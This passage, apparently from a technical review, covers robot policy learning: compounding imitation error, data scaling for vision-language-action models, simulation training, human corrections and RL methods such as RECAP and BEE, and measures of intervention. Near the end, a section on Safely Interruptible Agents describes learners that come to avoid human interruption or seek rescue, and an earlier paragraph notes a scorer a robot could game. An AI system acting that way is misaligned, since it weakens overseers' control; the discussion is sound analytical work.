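J is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert. The extra factor is needed because ε is an average over the whole task, and the errors may all occur at the beginning.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, which is ten seconds of movement at 50 Hz, the bound is 250 bad steps out of 500. The policy reaches this bound if all the error falls on the first step, because half the runs then fail immediately and all 500 of their steps are bad. If the errors are spread evenly, about 39% of runs contain a mistake, and the average across all runs is 107 bad steps. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the average would be half a bad step per run.

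Where a robot falls in this range depends on whether it can recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if an expert taking over after any mistake would lose at most u steps, the policy loses at most uTε more steps than the expert. With u = 10, that is five steps instead of 250. But this bound requires ε to be the error in situations the *policy* gets into, which ordinary demonstrations do not cover. Their method, DAgger, collects that data by having an expert label the states the policy visits.

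A robot arm's actions are continuous, so its policy is always slightly off, and counting mistakes only roughly models its error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that this error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that two practices already in use help, which are outputting actions in chunks and including demonstrations that deliberately stray from the ideal path.

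Chunks help only if the error per chunk grows more slowly than the chunk's length. With 50 actions per chunk, the 500 steps above become ten decisions. If a chunk is 50 times as likely to go wrong as a single action, the bound is 10² × 0.05 = 5 bad decisions, or 250 steps, the same as without chunks.

### What more data buys

Physical Intelligence tested which data mattered by training π0.5 several times and leaving out one source each time. The base was about 400 hours from the mobile robots used in the tests. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives these success rates, in percent, averaged over individual subtasks such as moving one object to its place:

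| Training data | In-distribution test | Objects of unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83 | 94 |
| Without web images and text | 82 | 74 |
| Without the data collected for π0 on other robots | 67 | 49 |
| Without data from fixed arms in other homes | 57 | 31 |

Web data made almost no difference except when the robot had to handle a new kind of object. Data from other robots and homes helped in both tests, even though most of it came from robots without wheels. The company also varied the number of homes in the mobile robot's data. When that data covered about 100 homes and all the other sources were included, π0.5 did about as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home. Most of these measurements come from mock homes built for testing, but the paper, *π0.5* (2025), also reports a final evaluation in three real homes.

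Lin and colleagues ran a larger comparison at the Toyota Research Institute, with 89 policies, 58,000 simulated runs and 2,835 real ones. They started with 523 hours of demonstrations from their own robots and added other sources one at a time. Data from other robots helped with unseen tasks, changed lighting and unfamiliar wording, as did picture-and-text data, including written descriptions of videos of people. Neither significantly changed performance on familiar tasks. This is consistent with the π0.5 results, because Physical Intelligence ran all its tests in homes that were new to the robot. Data from other sources seems to help more when a task differs more from the robot's own demonstrations.

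Lin and colleagues' policy, trained on all the useful data sources combined, completed 72.6% of runs on unseen simulated tasks. They then fine-tuned it on three long real-world tasks, such as packing items into a string bag, with 200 demonstrations per task. The fine-tuned policy completed 90.2% of the work on average, but this figure includes partial credit for unfinished attempts, so it is not a success rate.

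The quantity of data also matters. Xiaomi trained its model on different amounts of data and tested it on four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms. When training started from the vision-language model alone, without the large first stage of action training, the model succeeded 26% of the time. About 2,500 hours of that first stage raised the success rate to 53%, and 20,000 hours raised it to 75%, though the last doubling added only six points. A model twice the size reached 79%. The full dataset has over 100,000 hours, but this experiment did not measure the effect of using more than 20,000.

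Success rates are lower on harder tests. On RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchens, Xiaomi's model succeeds 57.4% of the time, but only 32.1% on multi-step tasks that were not in its training data. Its 13.93% on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, was the best of the ten models compared. LingBot-VLA and π0.5 were each fine-tuned on 130 demonstrations per task, then tested on 100 real tasks across four types of robot. LingBot-VLA averaged a 16.87% success rate and π0.5 averaged 13.00%. In simulation, LingBot-VLA scored above 86%. It made partial progress on some of the real tasks it failed, completing about 35% of the steps overall, but a robot that finishes only one task in six still needs a person beside it.

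### The people behind the hours

One person working full time, or about 2,000 hours a year, would need about ten years to record 20,000 hours of teleoperation and fifty to record Xiaomi's 100,000. These are underestimates because recorded hours exclude setting up scenes, repeating bad takes, and evaluation. Wu and colleagues ran 22,500 evaluation trials of up to three minutes each, which could add another 1,125 hours with people resetting the objects.

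Xiaomi reached its total by collecting most of the data without robots. People carried out tasks in homes, shops, factories and offices using handheld grippers fitted with cameras. Software cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and a vision-language model described what changed in each, which took about two weeks for the whole collection. In a second stage, Xiaomi trained the model to control real robot arms and follow ordinary commands, using about 10,000 hours of more carefully labelled data, over 7,200 of them from its own robots. The handheld recordings last more than eleven times as long as Goldberg's one year of robot data.

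Broad pretraining can reduce the time people spend recording demonstrations for later tasks. People recorded 338 and 400 hours for two tasks to train *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), Xiaomi's previous model. Its newer model learned four other tasks from 36 hours in total and succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5. The saving is hard to quantify because there were only ten trials per task and the two Xiaomi models were given different tasks.

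### Learning in simulation

In a simulator, falls cause no damage, resetting a robot takes a line of code, and thousands of robots can practise at once, faster than real time. However, a policy may learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies friction, motor strength, lighting and camera position from one simulated robot or episode to the next. A policy that works across all these variations is more likely to work on a real robot, even though it has never been trained on one.

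Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company trained its Figure 02 humanoid to walk in simulation. Thousands of simulated copies, each with slightly different physical properties, walked over varied ground while the simulator tripped and shoved them. This produced years of simulated walking in a few hours. The reward favoured the requested speed, low power use, stability and resemblance to recorded human walking, which was included because reinforcement learning alone may settle on an ugly gait. On the real robot, a torque controller running at about a thousand cycles a second compensates for errors in how the simulator modelled the motors. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual tuning, but did not publish how often they fell.

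*FetchMan* applies the approach to a Unitree G1 humanoid that has to walk to a bowl and pick it up, using only its cameras and joint readings. Rayyan and colleagues replaced human demonstrators with a script that reads the bowl's exact position from the simulator. The script produced about 650 hours of demonstrations across some 150,000 simulated scenes, using roughly 40 GPU-hours.

When the policy was trained to imitate the script, its success rate in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, but tripling the data after that brought no improvement. The researchers attribute the plateau to missing information that more demonstrations from the same script don't supply. The script tracks whether it is reaching, descending, closing the gripper or lifting, while the policy must infer the phase from a single moment's images.

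They then improved the policy with RL. The policy made eight attempts from each starting point, with a reward of 1 for picking up the bowl and 0 otherwise, and training made the actions from the successful attempts in each group more likely. This requires eight identical starts, which are easy to set up in simulation but practically impossible with a real bowl. The success rate rose to 83%. The policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations never got above 42% with the same procedure, because too many groups contained no successful attempt to learn from.

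On the real robot, in rooms it had never seen and with no real-world training data, the improved policy succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, up from 17 of 30 before RL. With so few attempts, some of the gain could be luck, although the policy also improved in simulation. It handles only bowls. A version trained on many kinds of object succeeded in 62% of simulated attempts, and the researchers report that it also worked on the real robot but don't give a success rate.

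*FetchMan* used no human demonstrations of the task, but it still took plenty of human work. People wrote the script, chose what to randomise, and built on a large existing library of simulated houses and objects. *HuG* (2026), another humanoid grasping policy trained in simulation and tested on shelves, benches and tables, needed a filter to remove training poses that the joints could reach but the robot's dynamics did not allow.

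### Why walking transferred first

Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects. A walking robot touches the world mostly through its feet, and its policy can work from a short list of joint angles and velocities, so the simulator needs a decent model of the robot's body and the ground but no realistic images. Handling objects adds cameras, so the simulated rooms must look enough like real ones for vision to work. It also involves contact between fingers and objects of every shape and stiffness, which is harder to model than a foot on a floor. Rayyan and colleagues add that varied simulated objects are scarce and expensive to make.

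Small errors probably also matter more in manipulation than in walking. If a foot lands a centimetre out of place, the robot can usually correct for it with the next step, but a finger that is a centimetre off may tip the bowl over.

The *FetchMan* results suggest that the remaining difficulty comes more from variety than from any single grasp. With the robot already standing at the bowl, it succeeded 79% of the time in simulation and 77.2% in reality. Transfer can still fail for reasons that simulation does not reveal. With a different vision network, the policy trained by imitation alone completed 42% of simulated fetches but none of ten real ones. When it commanded absolute joint angles instead of changes from the current ones, it completed 45% in simulation and none in reality.

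### Faults and how they look on the robot

Many faults in a first policy are recognisable from the robot's behaviour:

- The arm starts well, strays a little and then does something no demonstrator did. This is compounding error, and the data probably contains too few recoveries.
- The hand hesitates between two objects or heads for the gap between them. The network is averaging demonstrations that disagree.
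- The robot closes its gripper too early, while still out of reach. *FetchMan*'s policy did this before RL, because it could not tell which phase of the task it was in.
- It repeats a step it has finished. Most VLAs receive only the current images, so if the scene looks the same before and after the step, nothing in the input distinguishes the two.
- Someone moves the cup and the hand carries on to where the cup used to be. The chunks are too long, or the robot executes too much of each one.
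- The robot sits still at the start. Pauses left in the demonstrations can teach this, which is one reason to cut them out.
- It picks up a pen when told "pen" but not when asked for a writing tool. Robot training may have worn away some of the language model's knowledge, or the data held too few phrasings.
- It goes to the right object and fumbles the last centimetre. In the Toyota tests, policies with less pretraining failed to fit a cap on a bottle, misaligned a spatula and struggled to grasp a transparent cup.
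- It works in the laboratory and fails under a different lamp or on a different table. The training scenes were too alike, and a test in the same laboratory would not have exposed the problem.

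## Improving the policy by practice and correction on the real robot

Policies trained on demonstrations fail in situations that no demonstrator thought to record, and developers often discover these situations only when the robot attempts the job. They can then let the robot practise and score its attempts, or have a person correct it as it works. Most recent systems do both. Practice came first, and for one task it needed very few people.

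### Grasping without demonstrators

In 2016 Levine, Pastor and colleagues at Google published *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data Collection*. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms made more than 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. A network learned to predict from a camera image how likely a hand movement was to end in a successful grasp, and the robot chose movements with a high predicted chance of success. People did little beyond turning the machines on and swapping the objects in the bins.

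Picking from a bin suits this approach unusually well. The robot could score its own grasps, because fingers that closed all the way had missed the object. For thin objects, the software compared pictures of the bin before and after the hand let go. Letting go also returned the object to the bin, and the task needed no other reset because any jumble of objects is a fair starting point.

Two years later *QT-Opt*, by Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, applied full reinforcement learning to the same kind of setup. Its network estimated each movement's Q-value, the total reward the robot can expect if it makes that movement now and acts well afterwards. So the robot could choose a movement that grasps nothing but makes a later grasp easier, such as nudging a block away from its neighbours. After 580,000 attempts on seven arms, the system picked up unfamiliar objects 96% of the time.

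### Undoing the work

A robot that has hung up a coat cannot practice again until someone takes the coat off the hook. Reset-free RL tries to have the robot do this reset itself. The simplest version trains one policy to do the task and another to undo it, and alternates between them. *Self-Improving Robots*, by Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues in 2023, used this method, starting from a small set of demonstrations. The system also learned its reward from the demonstrations, by training a network to distinguish demonstrated states from those the robot reached.

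In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Gupta, Yu and colleagues had a robot hand practise several related skills, such as moving an object to the centre of the table, turning it and lifting it. If the hand dropped the object while lifting, it went on to practise recentring. Failure at one skill became a starting point for another, so nobody had to put the object back.

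These schemes fail when the robot does something it cannot reverse, such as letting an object roll off the table or spilling coffee grounds into the water tank. *Leave No Trace*, by Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues in 2017, addressed this by estimating how likely the undoing policy was to get back to the start. When the estimate falls too low, the robot abandons the attempt and returns while it still can. In simulation, this reduced the number of manual resets but could not eliminate them, because the robot learns which states are irreversible partly by ending up in them.

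Learning from failure is acceptable when the robot might drop a block, but not when it might injure a person's hand. Unattended practice has mostly taken place in bins and on fenced tables, with expendable objects. Even there, practice wears down the robot, and *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) counts this wear among the drawbacks of every failed attempt.

Automatic scoring can also go wrong, because training rewards whatever the scorer accepts. One task in *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) was to lay a cloth over a target frame. Software found the outlines of the cloth and the target in the camera image and counted the attempt as a success if the overlap exceeded 85% of their combined area at any point. A robot that aligned the cloth and then dragged it away would pass, much like the kitchen robot that dropped the plate before putting it away. For the other tasks, an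 operator pressed a button when the job was done.

### Taking over at the right moment

The alternative to waiting for a score is for a person to show the robot what it should have done. Ross and colleagues' DAgger, the method introduced earlier as an answer to compounding error, does this in rounds:

1. The current policy runs the task and the system records the states it visits.
2. An expert labels those states with the action they would have taken.
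3. The new labels join all the earlier data, and the policy trains again on everything.

DAgger's bound on lost steps is uTε. It grows with T instead of T² because the expert has labelled the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. The robot has T chances to go wrong, each with probability ε, and each mistake loses at most the u steps that an expert would need to recover.

Step 2 is awkward with a real arm because the expert has to specify how hard to turn each joint without controlling the arm or seeing the effect. HG-DAgger (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) lets the expert watch and take over when the robot seems about to get into trouble, and records the expert's actions only during the takeover. Most robotics teams now mean something like this by "corrections". However, the linear bound does not automatically carry over. The bound requires labels for the states the policy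 visits, and the expert supplies them only after taking over. If the expert is two seconds late, the data include the recovery but no correct action for the moment of the mistake.

Corrections can make a policy worse. Zhao and colleagues started with a policy that plugged in a phone charger 90% of the time and applied DAgger for 90 attempts, after which success fell to 63.3%. The result comes from one task and a small amount of data, but it fits their other finding that people's raw corrections were too inconsistent to copy directly.

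*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2025) presents HIL-SERL, which combines human takeovers with RL. The robot starts from a few dozen demonstrations, and a network trained on labelled images classifies each attempt as a success or failure. A person with a hand controller steps in when the robot gets stuck. Half of every training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's ordinary experience. Because the policy is trained to maximize reward, it can depart from a correction when it finds something better.

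On most of its tasks, which included inserting a memory card into a circuit board and assembling furniture, HIL-SERL reached a success rate of 100% or close to it after 1 to 2.5 hours of training on the robot. Its success rate was about twice that of comparable imitation policies, and the robot worked 1.8 times as fast. The person intervened often at the start of training and hardly at all by the end.

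HIL-SERL has done less well on longer tasks when other groups have tested it. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on hanging up a snack packet, with 90 attempts in total, the operator had to stay in control for over 90% of the time and the policy never succeeded. Xu and colleagues could not get it to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable. HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch and chooses one action at a time, so a single reward at the end has to influence hundreds of earlier decisions. Both groups addressed this by starting from a VLA. They were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods, but the explanation is plausible.

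### RECAP

Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in November 2025 to improve a whole VLA using demonstrations, corrections and unaided attempts together. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applied it to π0.6, the successor to the company's π0.5 model. A version revised for a robotics conference in July 2026 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) was more cautious about the corrections.

The reward is the same for every task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward at step t is

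- 0 if t is the last step and the attempt succeeded,
- −C if t is the last step and the attempt failed, where C is a large number,
- −1 at every other step.

If a successful attempt has 80 steps to go, the rewards still to come add up to about −80. A separate network, the value function V, learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction. Its vision-language model has 670 million parameters. For each image, the network assigns probabilities to 201 possible values, and it is trained to match the total reward received over the rest of the attempt.

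The advantage of the actions taken at a given moment is the reward over the next N steps, plus the value at the end of them, minus the value at the beginning:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ)

Suppose the predicted number of steps remaining falls from 80 to 60 while the robot takes 10 steps. The rewards add up to −10, the later value is −60 and the earlier one is −80, so the advantage is A = −10 − 60 + 80 = +10. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10. If the prediction had fallen only to 70, as expected, the advantage would be zero. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 85, the advantage is −10 − 85 + 80 = −15.

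The advantage can show a mistake well before the attempt fails. Physical Intelligence's company post *π*0.6* (2025) gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine. The robot may be struggling because it picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle. A good value function drops at the grasp, so training can penalise the grasp as well as the fumbling that followed.

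RECAP then turns each advantage into a short text label. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the VLA's input for that example contains "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The threshold varies by task and need not be zero, so the +10 above would usually, but not always, count as positive. In pretraining, the developers set it at the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions for the task. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, and learns what kind of action goes with each label. When the robot works, the VLA's input always contains "Advantage: positive".

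An invented example shows why this improves the policy. Suppose that in one situation the robot has gripped the portafilter straight in 40% of attempts and crooked in 60%, and that 80% of the straight grips and 20% of the crooked ones earned the positive label. Straight grips then make up 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, of the positive examples. A policy that has learned these proportions grips straight 73% of the time, rather than 40%, when its input contains the positive label, and it needs no new demonstrations to do so. But if the robot had never tried a straight grip, there would be none to select. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on randomness in the policy and on people's corrections to find new solutions.

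RECAP takes this indirect route because standard RL methods raise or lower the probability of each action, and a flow-matching model has no convenient way to compute that probability. The developers compared RECAP with a variant of PPO (a common RL method) modified to work around this problem, and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones. All three used the same robot data on folding T-shirts and shorts. Both alternatives had far lower throughput (successful completions per hour) than RECAP.

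### Coffee, cartons and shirts

The full procedure begins with pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The developers then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, with every example marked positive, and let it attempt the task. Next, they retrain the value function and the policy on all the data collected so far. Each round starts from the pretrained networks because errors tend to accumulate when training continues from the previous round's networks. A round of retraining took about 200 hours on average on an H100 graphics processor. The robot does not need the value function when it runs the policy, so RECAP does not slow the policy down.

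The robot was a fixed pair of arms with simple grippers and three cameras. The last column of this table compares the final policy with the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone.

| Task | What counts as success | Time limit | Effect of practice and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | one item folded and stacked | 200 s | faster, with success already near its maximum |
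| Mixed laundry, scored on a button-up shirt | shirt folded and stacked | 500 s | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | every step done, nothing dropped or spilled | 200 s | throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Packaging box | folded, labelled and placed in a crate | 600 s | more successes in each round, and throughput doubled in the second |

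The final success rate was about 90% or higher on every task except the mixed laundry. Physical Intelligence also claims in its post that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. That is hard to reconcile with failures falling by about half, since a policy that reaches 90% by halving its failures must have started near 80%.

Practice without corrections was enough for the easier folding task. In each of two rounds, four robots collected 300 attempts with nobody taking over. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and throughput rose by half over both rounds. In another test, the developers laid out a T-shirt in a way that usually made the robot fold it wrongly, and required the collar to be centred and face up. Two rounds of 600 unaided attempts raised the success rate to 97%. Corrections help more when the policy would not find a solution by itself, but removing the unaided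 attempts from the training data made the laundry policy worse. Amin and colleagues generally got the best results by using both corrections and unaided attempts.

For the boxes, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert ready to take over. At up to ten minutes each, the attempts could take 320 hours of robot time, with the expert on duty for 120 of them. People also had to demonstrate the task beforehand, then score and reset all 1,920 attempts. RECAP therefore saves some of the steering but little of the labour around each attempt.

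RECAP also produced the policy used in the 13-hour espresso run. According to the company's post, the robot worked from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours, not 13. A person kept updating the robot's instructions throughout, so the run is good evidence that the arms can keep repeating a delicate routine but weaker evidence that the robot could do so unsupervised.

### Training a small network beside a large one

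Retraining a whole VLA between rounds of practice takes days of computing, and for many jobs the VLA already handles most of the task well enough. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) observes that picking up a screwdriver may be easy while lining it up with a tiny screw is much harder. The company's RL Token method leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a small network to take over for the few seconds that are hard.

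For this, Xu and colleagues needed a short summary of what the VLA had extracted from its images. They trained an additional network to compress the VLA's internal values into one list of numbers, the RL token, from which a second network could reconstruct the originals. A small policy, the actor, receives the token, the robot's joint or hand position, and the action chunk that the VLA proposes. It outputs an edited chunk of ten actions, or a fifth of a second of movement. Another small network, the critic, learns the Q-value of whole chunks. The actor's training minimises

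−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²,

where x is the token together with the robot's position, a is the actor's chunk and ã is the VLA's. The first term favours actions that lead to success. The second keeps them near the VLA's proposal, and β sets the balance. When the researchers set β to zero, performance fell more than with any other change they tried. They also hid the VLA's proposal in a random part of the training examples, because otherwise the actor might simply copy it.

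The tasks were driving a small screw, threading a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. On the critical part of the screw task, success rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA alone already inserted the cable and the charger reliably, but training made the critical part of those tasks about three times as fast. Half of the robot's final Ethernet insertions were faster than any of the expert demonstrations. Before training, the VLA would touch the port, back off and try again. The trained policy pushed the plug in and, if it got stuck, wiggled it while pressing. None of the demonstrators had done this, so the policy is unlikely to have learned it by imitation.

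Each task required 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets and other delays. On the Ethernet task, 5 minutes of data took about 40 minutes to collect. People had also recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task beforehand. During training, an operator decided when to hand control from the VLA to the actor, corrected it if necessary and marked the outcome. The VLA can later learn to make the handover itself. Full tasks remained harder than the critical parts alone, because the robot sometimes made mistakes in the grasp that came before.

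BEE, from researchers at South China University of Technology and the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, changes how such a system uses corrections. When a person takes over, RL Token stores the person's action in place of the VLA's proposal. The actor then trains on inputs it will never receive once deployed, when every proposal comes from the VLA. BEE stores both the person's action and the VLA's proposal, and trains a model to predict the difference between them and how much that difference tends to vary for each joint.

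It uses this prediction to limit the policy:

ρ = (1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

Here aᵢ is one of the D numbers in the policy's action chunk, âᵢ is the corrected value that the model predicts, and σᵢ is the predicted spread of people's corrections. On the phone-charging task, the spread was about three times as large for the least consistently corrected joint as for the most consistent one, so the formula gives the same deviation nine times as much weight on the most consistent joint. The policy therefore has to stay close to corrections that people make consistently, but has more freedom to seek reward where their corrections vary. Training adjusts how strongly the limit applies in each state, and the policy can exceed it.

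Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of attempts, 90 per real task and 45 for the simulated one. They compared BEE with their own version of RL Token and with DSRL, which leaves the VLA unchanged and learns which starting noise to feed into its flow-matching process. The last two columns give the share of training steps during which a person had control.

| Task | VLA alone | DSRL | RL Token | BEE | Person in control, RL Token | Person in control, BEE |
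|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100.0% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Snack hanging | 0.0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Cloth aligning | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Bowl placing (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

Leaving out the simulated task barely changes the comparison. BEE would average 91.7%, against 51.1% for RL Token and 46.1% for DSRL. The comparison still somewhat favors BEE. RL Token has no public code, so BEE's developers had to rebuild it, and their version reached 96.7% on phone charging with about three times as much data. The scores for phone charging and cloth aligning cover only the critical part of each task. Training was also far from unattended on cloth aligning, where a person steered for 65% of the steps. BEE does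 show fairly convincingly that a robot can learn more from each correction than it would by copying it.

SOP, another AgiBot system, published in January 2026, is designed to reduce the wait between rounds. A group of robots sends its attempts and corrections to a central computer, which continuously trains one shared VLA and sends back updates. The training method can be HG-DAgger or RECAP. Its developers report that the policy improves usefully within hours on tasks such as folding cloth and restocking groceries, and that learning speeds up almost in proportion to the number of robots. When training relies on human corrections, though, more robots also need more people watching them, at least early on.

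Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *VLRLA* that all such methods need tens of minutes to hours of data, and considerable human effort, for every new setting. Their policy keeps its weights fixed during deployment and adapts by using a memory of its recent attempts and rewards. It learned to do this from recorded histories in which performance gradually improves. On simulated tasks outside its training data, it averaged 60.6% success, compared with 53.3% for π0.5. The gain is modest, and the robot still needs a reward to adapt.

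### What a robot learns from being interrupted

In all the methods with corrections, a person sometimes takes control from the robot, and the training data include the results. Orseau and Armstrong asked in 2016, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, whether this changes what a robot comes to prefer. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It often rains, and a person then switches the robot off outdoors and carries it in. These interruptions lower the reward the robot records for going outside, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody wanted.

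Whether it does depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of going out. Suppose that fetching boxes is worth 10, sorting is worth 6, and a trip that ends with the robot being carried in is worth 0. The person interrupts half the trips. Sarsa, a classic RL algorithm, updates its estimate with the action that actually came next:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action taken there, whoever chose it, and γ discounts later rewards. (In practice each update moves the estimate only part of the way.) Ignoring the discount, going out averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot stays inside. Q-learning uses the best available action instead:

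Q(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The robot goes out because its best action once outside is to carry on, which is worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa has it only after a small change. The proof requires that some attempts continue uninterrupted, since otherwise the robot never learns the value of carrying on.

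Plain DAgger and HG-DAgger copy the person's actions and have no reward to distort, so any harm comes from copying poor actions. The critics in RL Token and BEE resemble Q-learning because they estimate the next state's value from what the robot's own policy would do there, rather than from what the person did. The resemblance is imperfect. If a person always takes over in a certain situation, the critic has no examples of the robot handling it, so its estimate there is a guess. In RL Token, the policy's own choice may also reflect the person's action, because that action replaces the VLA's proposal in the data.

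RECAP is closer to Sarsa. Its value function learns from what happened in the rest of each attempt, including anything the person did. In the worked case above, the robot had 80 steps to go. Suppose it spends the next 10 steps tangling the shirt so badly that it would need 150 more on its own, but the operator takes over and the attempt ends in success after 50 more. If the operator usually steps in at such tangles, the value function learns −50 for them, and the advantage is −10 − 50 + 80 = +20. Without help, the advantage would be −10 − 150 + 80 = −80. The operator's help therefore changes the label on the actions that caused the tangle from negative to positive.

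In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the robot learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it. The likely distortion in RECAP is the opposite, in that the robot could learn to get into trouble where help comes quickly. This follows from how the algorithm works, but its developers have not reported seeing it. The unaided attempts should limit the distortion, since they include the poor outcomes when the robot gets into trouble and nobody helps. A few rounds of retraining also leave little time for such a habit to develop.

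RECAP also labels every correction as positive, regardless of the value function's estimate. In 2025, Amin and colleagues called this reasonable if experts always correct well. In the 2026 version, they wrote that operators cannot guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over can itself be disruptive. A slow, cautious rescue therefore gets the same label as the robot's fastest folds. RECAP could use the estimated advantage to label corrections too, but it might then label a clumsy rescue as negative even if the rescue was necessary.

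RLIF, a 2024 method by Luo, Dong and colleagues, trains the robot to avoid interruptions by treating each human takeover as a penalty, and it needs no other reward. This works if people step in only when the robot is doing badly. If an operator stops the robot because a visitor has walked up to the table, RLIF penalizes what the robot was doing, even if it was going well. RECAP would have a similar problem if someone marked that attempt as a failure. Operators can avoid this by recording why they stopped the robot and leaving such attempts out of the training data, as long as enough uninterrupted attempts at the same job remain.

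## Measuring how much human help a robot still needs

Most published success rates come from short trials. A person sets out the objects, the robot makes one attempt, and the person notes the result and puts everything back. On a working day, each attempt starts from the state the last one left. A towel that the gripper has pushed into the corner of a bin stays there and makes the next grasp harder.

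Short tests also include too few attempts to measure a robot's failure rate precisely. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time has an 82% chance of a perfect score in 20 attempts, but a perfect score is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%. At 150 items an hour, a 1% failure rate means 1.5 failures an hour, and a 14% rate means 21. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers that has not yet been peer-reviewed, found that many real-robot studies run only 10 to 20 trials per task. Success rate was the only main measure in 57.9% of the papers, and just 16.7% gave confidence intervals or something similar.

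### Four ways to count help

If the 99% robot recovers from half its failures by itself, for instance by trying the grasp again, a person has to deal with the other half. That makes 0.75 interventions an hour, or a mean time between interventions (MTBI) of 80 minutes. An eight-hour shift would include six interventions on average, and if they occur independently, only about one shift in 400 would pass without any.

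| Measure | Calculation | This robot | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | interventions ÷ attempts, or ÷ hours | 0.5% of attempts, 0.75 an hour | how long each intervention takes |
| MTBI | operating time ÷ interventions | 80 minutes | how much work the robot does in that time |
| Throughput | successful tasks ÷ hours | 148.5 an hour | the help it needs and anything it breaks |
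| Human time | minutes people spend on the robot ÷ hours it works | 3 minutes if each rescue takes 4, or 60 if someone watches throughout | when the person has to be available |

Slowing the arm to half speed would double the MTBI to 160 minutes if the success rate stayed the same, but the robot would do half the work and need just as much help per item. Human time is the measure closest to what an employer pays for, but an average of three minutes an hour could mean one long repair at the end of the shift or six urgent calls. The difference matters a great deal when one person looks after several robots.

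All four measures also depend on what counts as an intervention. If the robot puts an item in the wrong box and nobody notices, its MTBI does not change.

### An hour on the conveyor

In February 2026 the company Tommoro Robotics published *Habilis-β* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which describes a VLA and a test that replaces single trials with an hour of repeated work. A two-armed humanoid packed boxes on a moving conveyor. In each cycle it took an item from one bin with its right hand and an item from another with its left, waited for an open box to pass, and dropped both items in. The bins held over 100 objects in loose heaps that shifted as the robot reached into them.

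An intervention was either a timeout, when the robot did not finish a cycle within its time limit, or an abort, when the operator had to stop it, for example with the emergency stop. The operator logged each one by pressing a button, and the robot and its surroundings were back in a starting state before the next cycle. Staff shuffled the bins by hand after five interventions in a row, and refilled them if the contents fell below 10% and the robot had failed three times in a row.

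Kang and colleagues compared their model with two others, each fine-tuned once on ordinary demonstrations and once on "play" and "cyclic" data. Play data are recordings of people steering a robot with no set task, and they include a lot of fumbling and regrasping. In cyclic data, the operator repeats the task without stopping, so the recordings show how the end of one cycle leads into the next.

| Model and data | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success rate |
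|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |
| π0.5, play and cyclic | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5, ordinary | 33 | 53.7 s | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, play and cyclic | 63 | 78.2 s | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β, play and cyclic | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |

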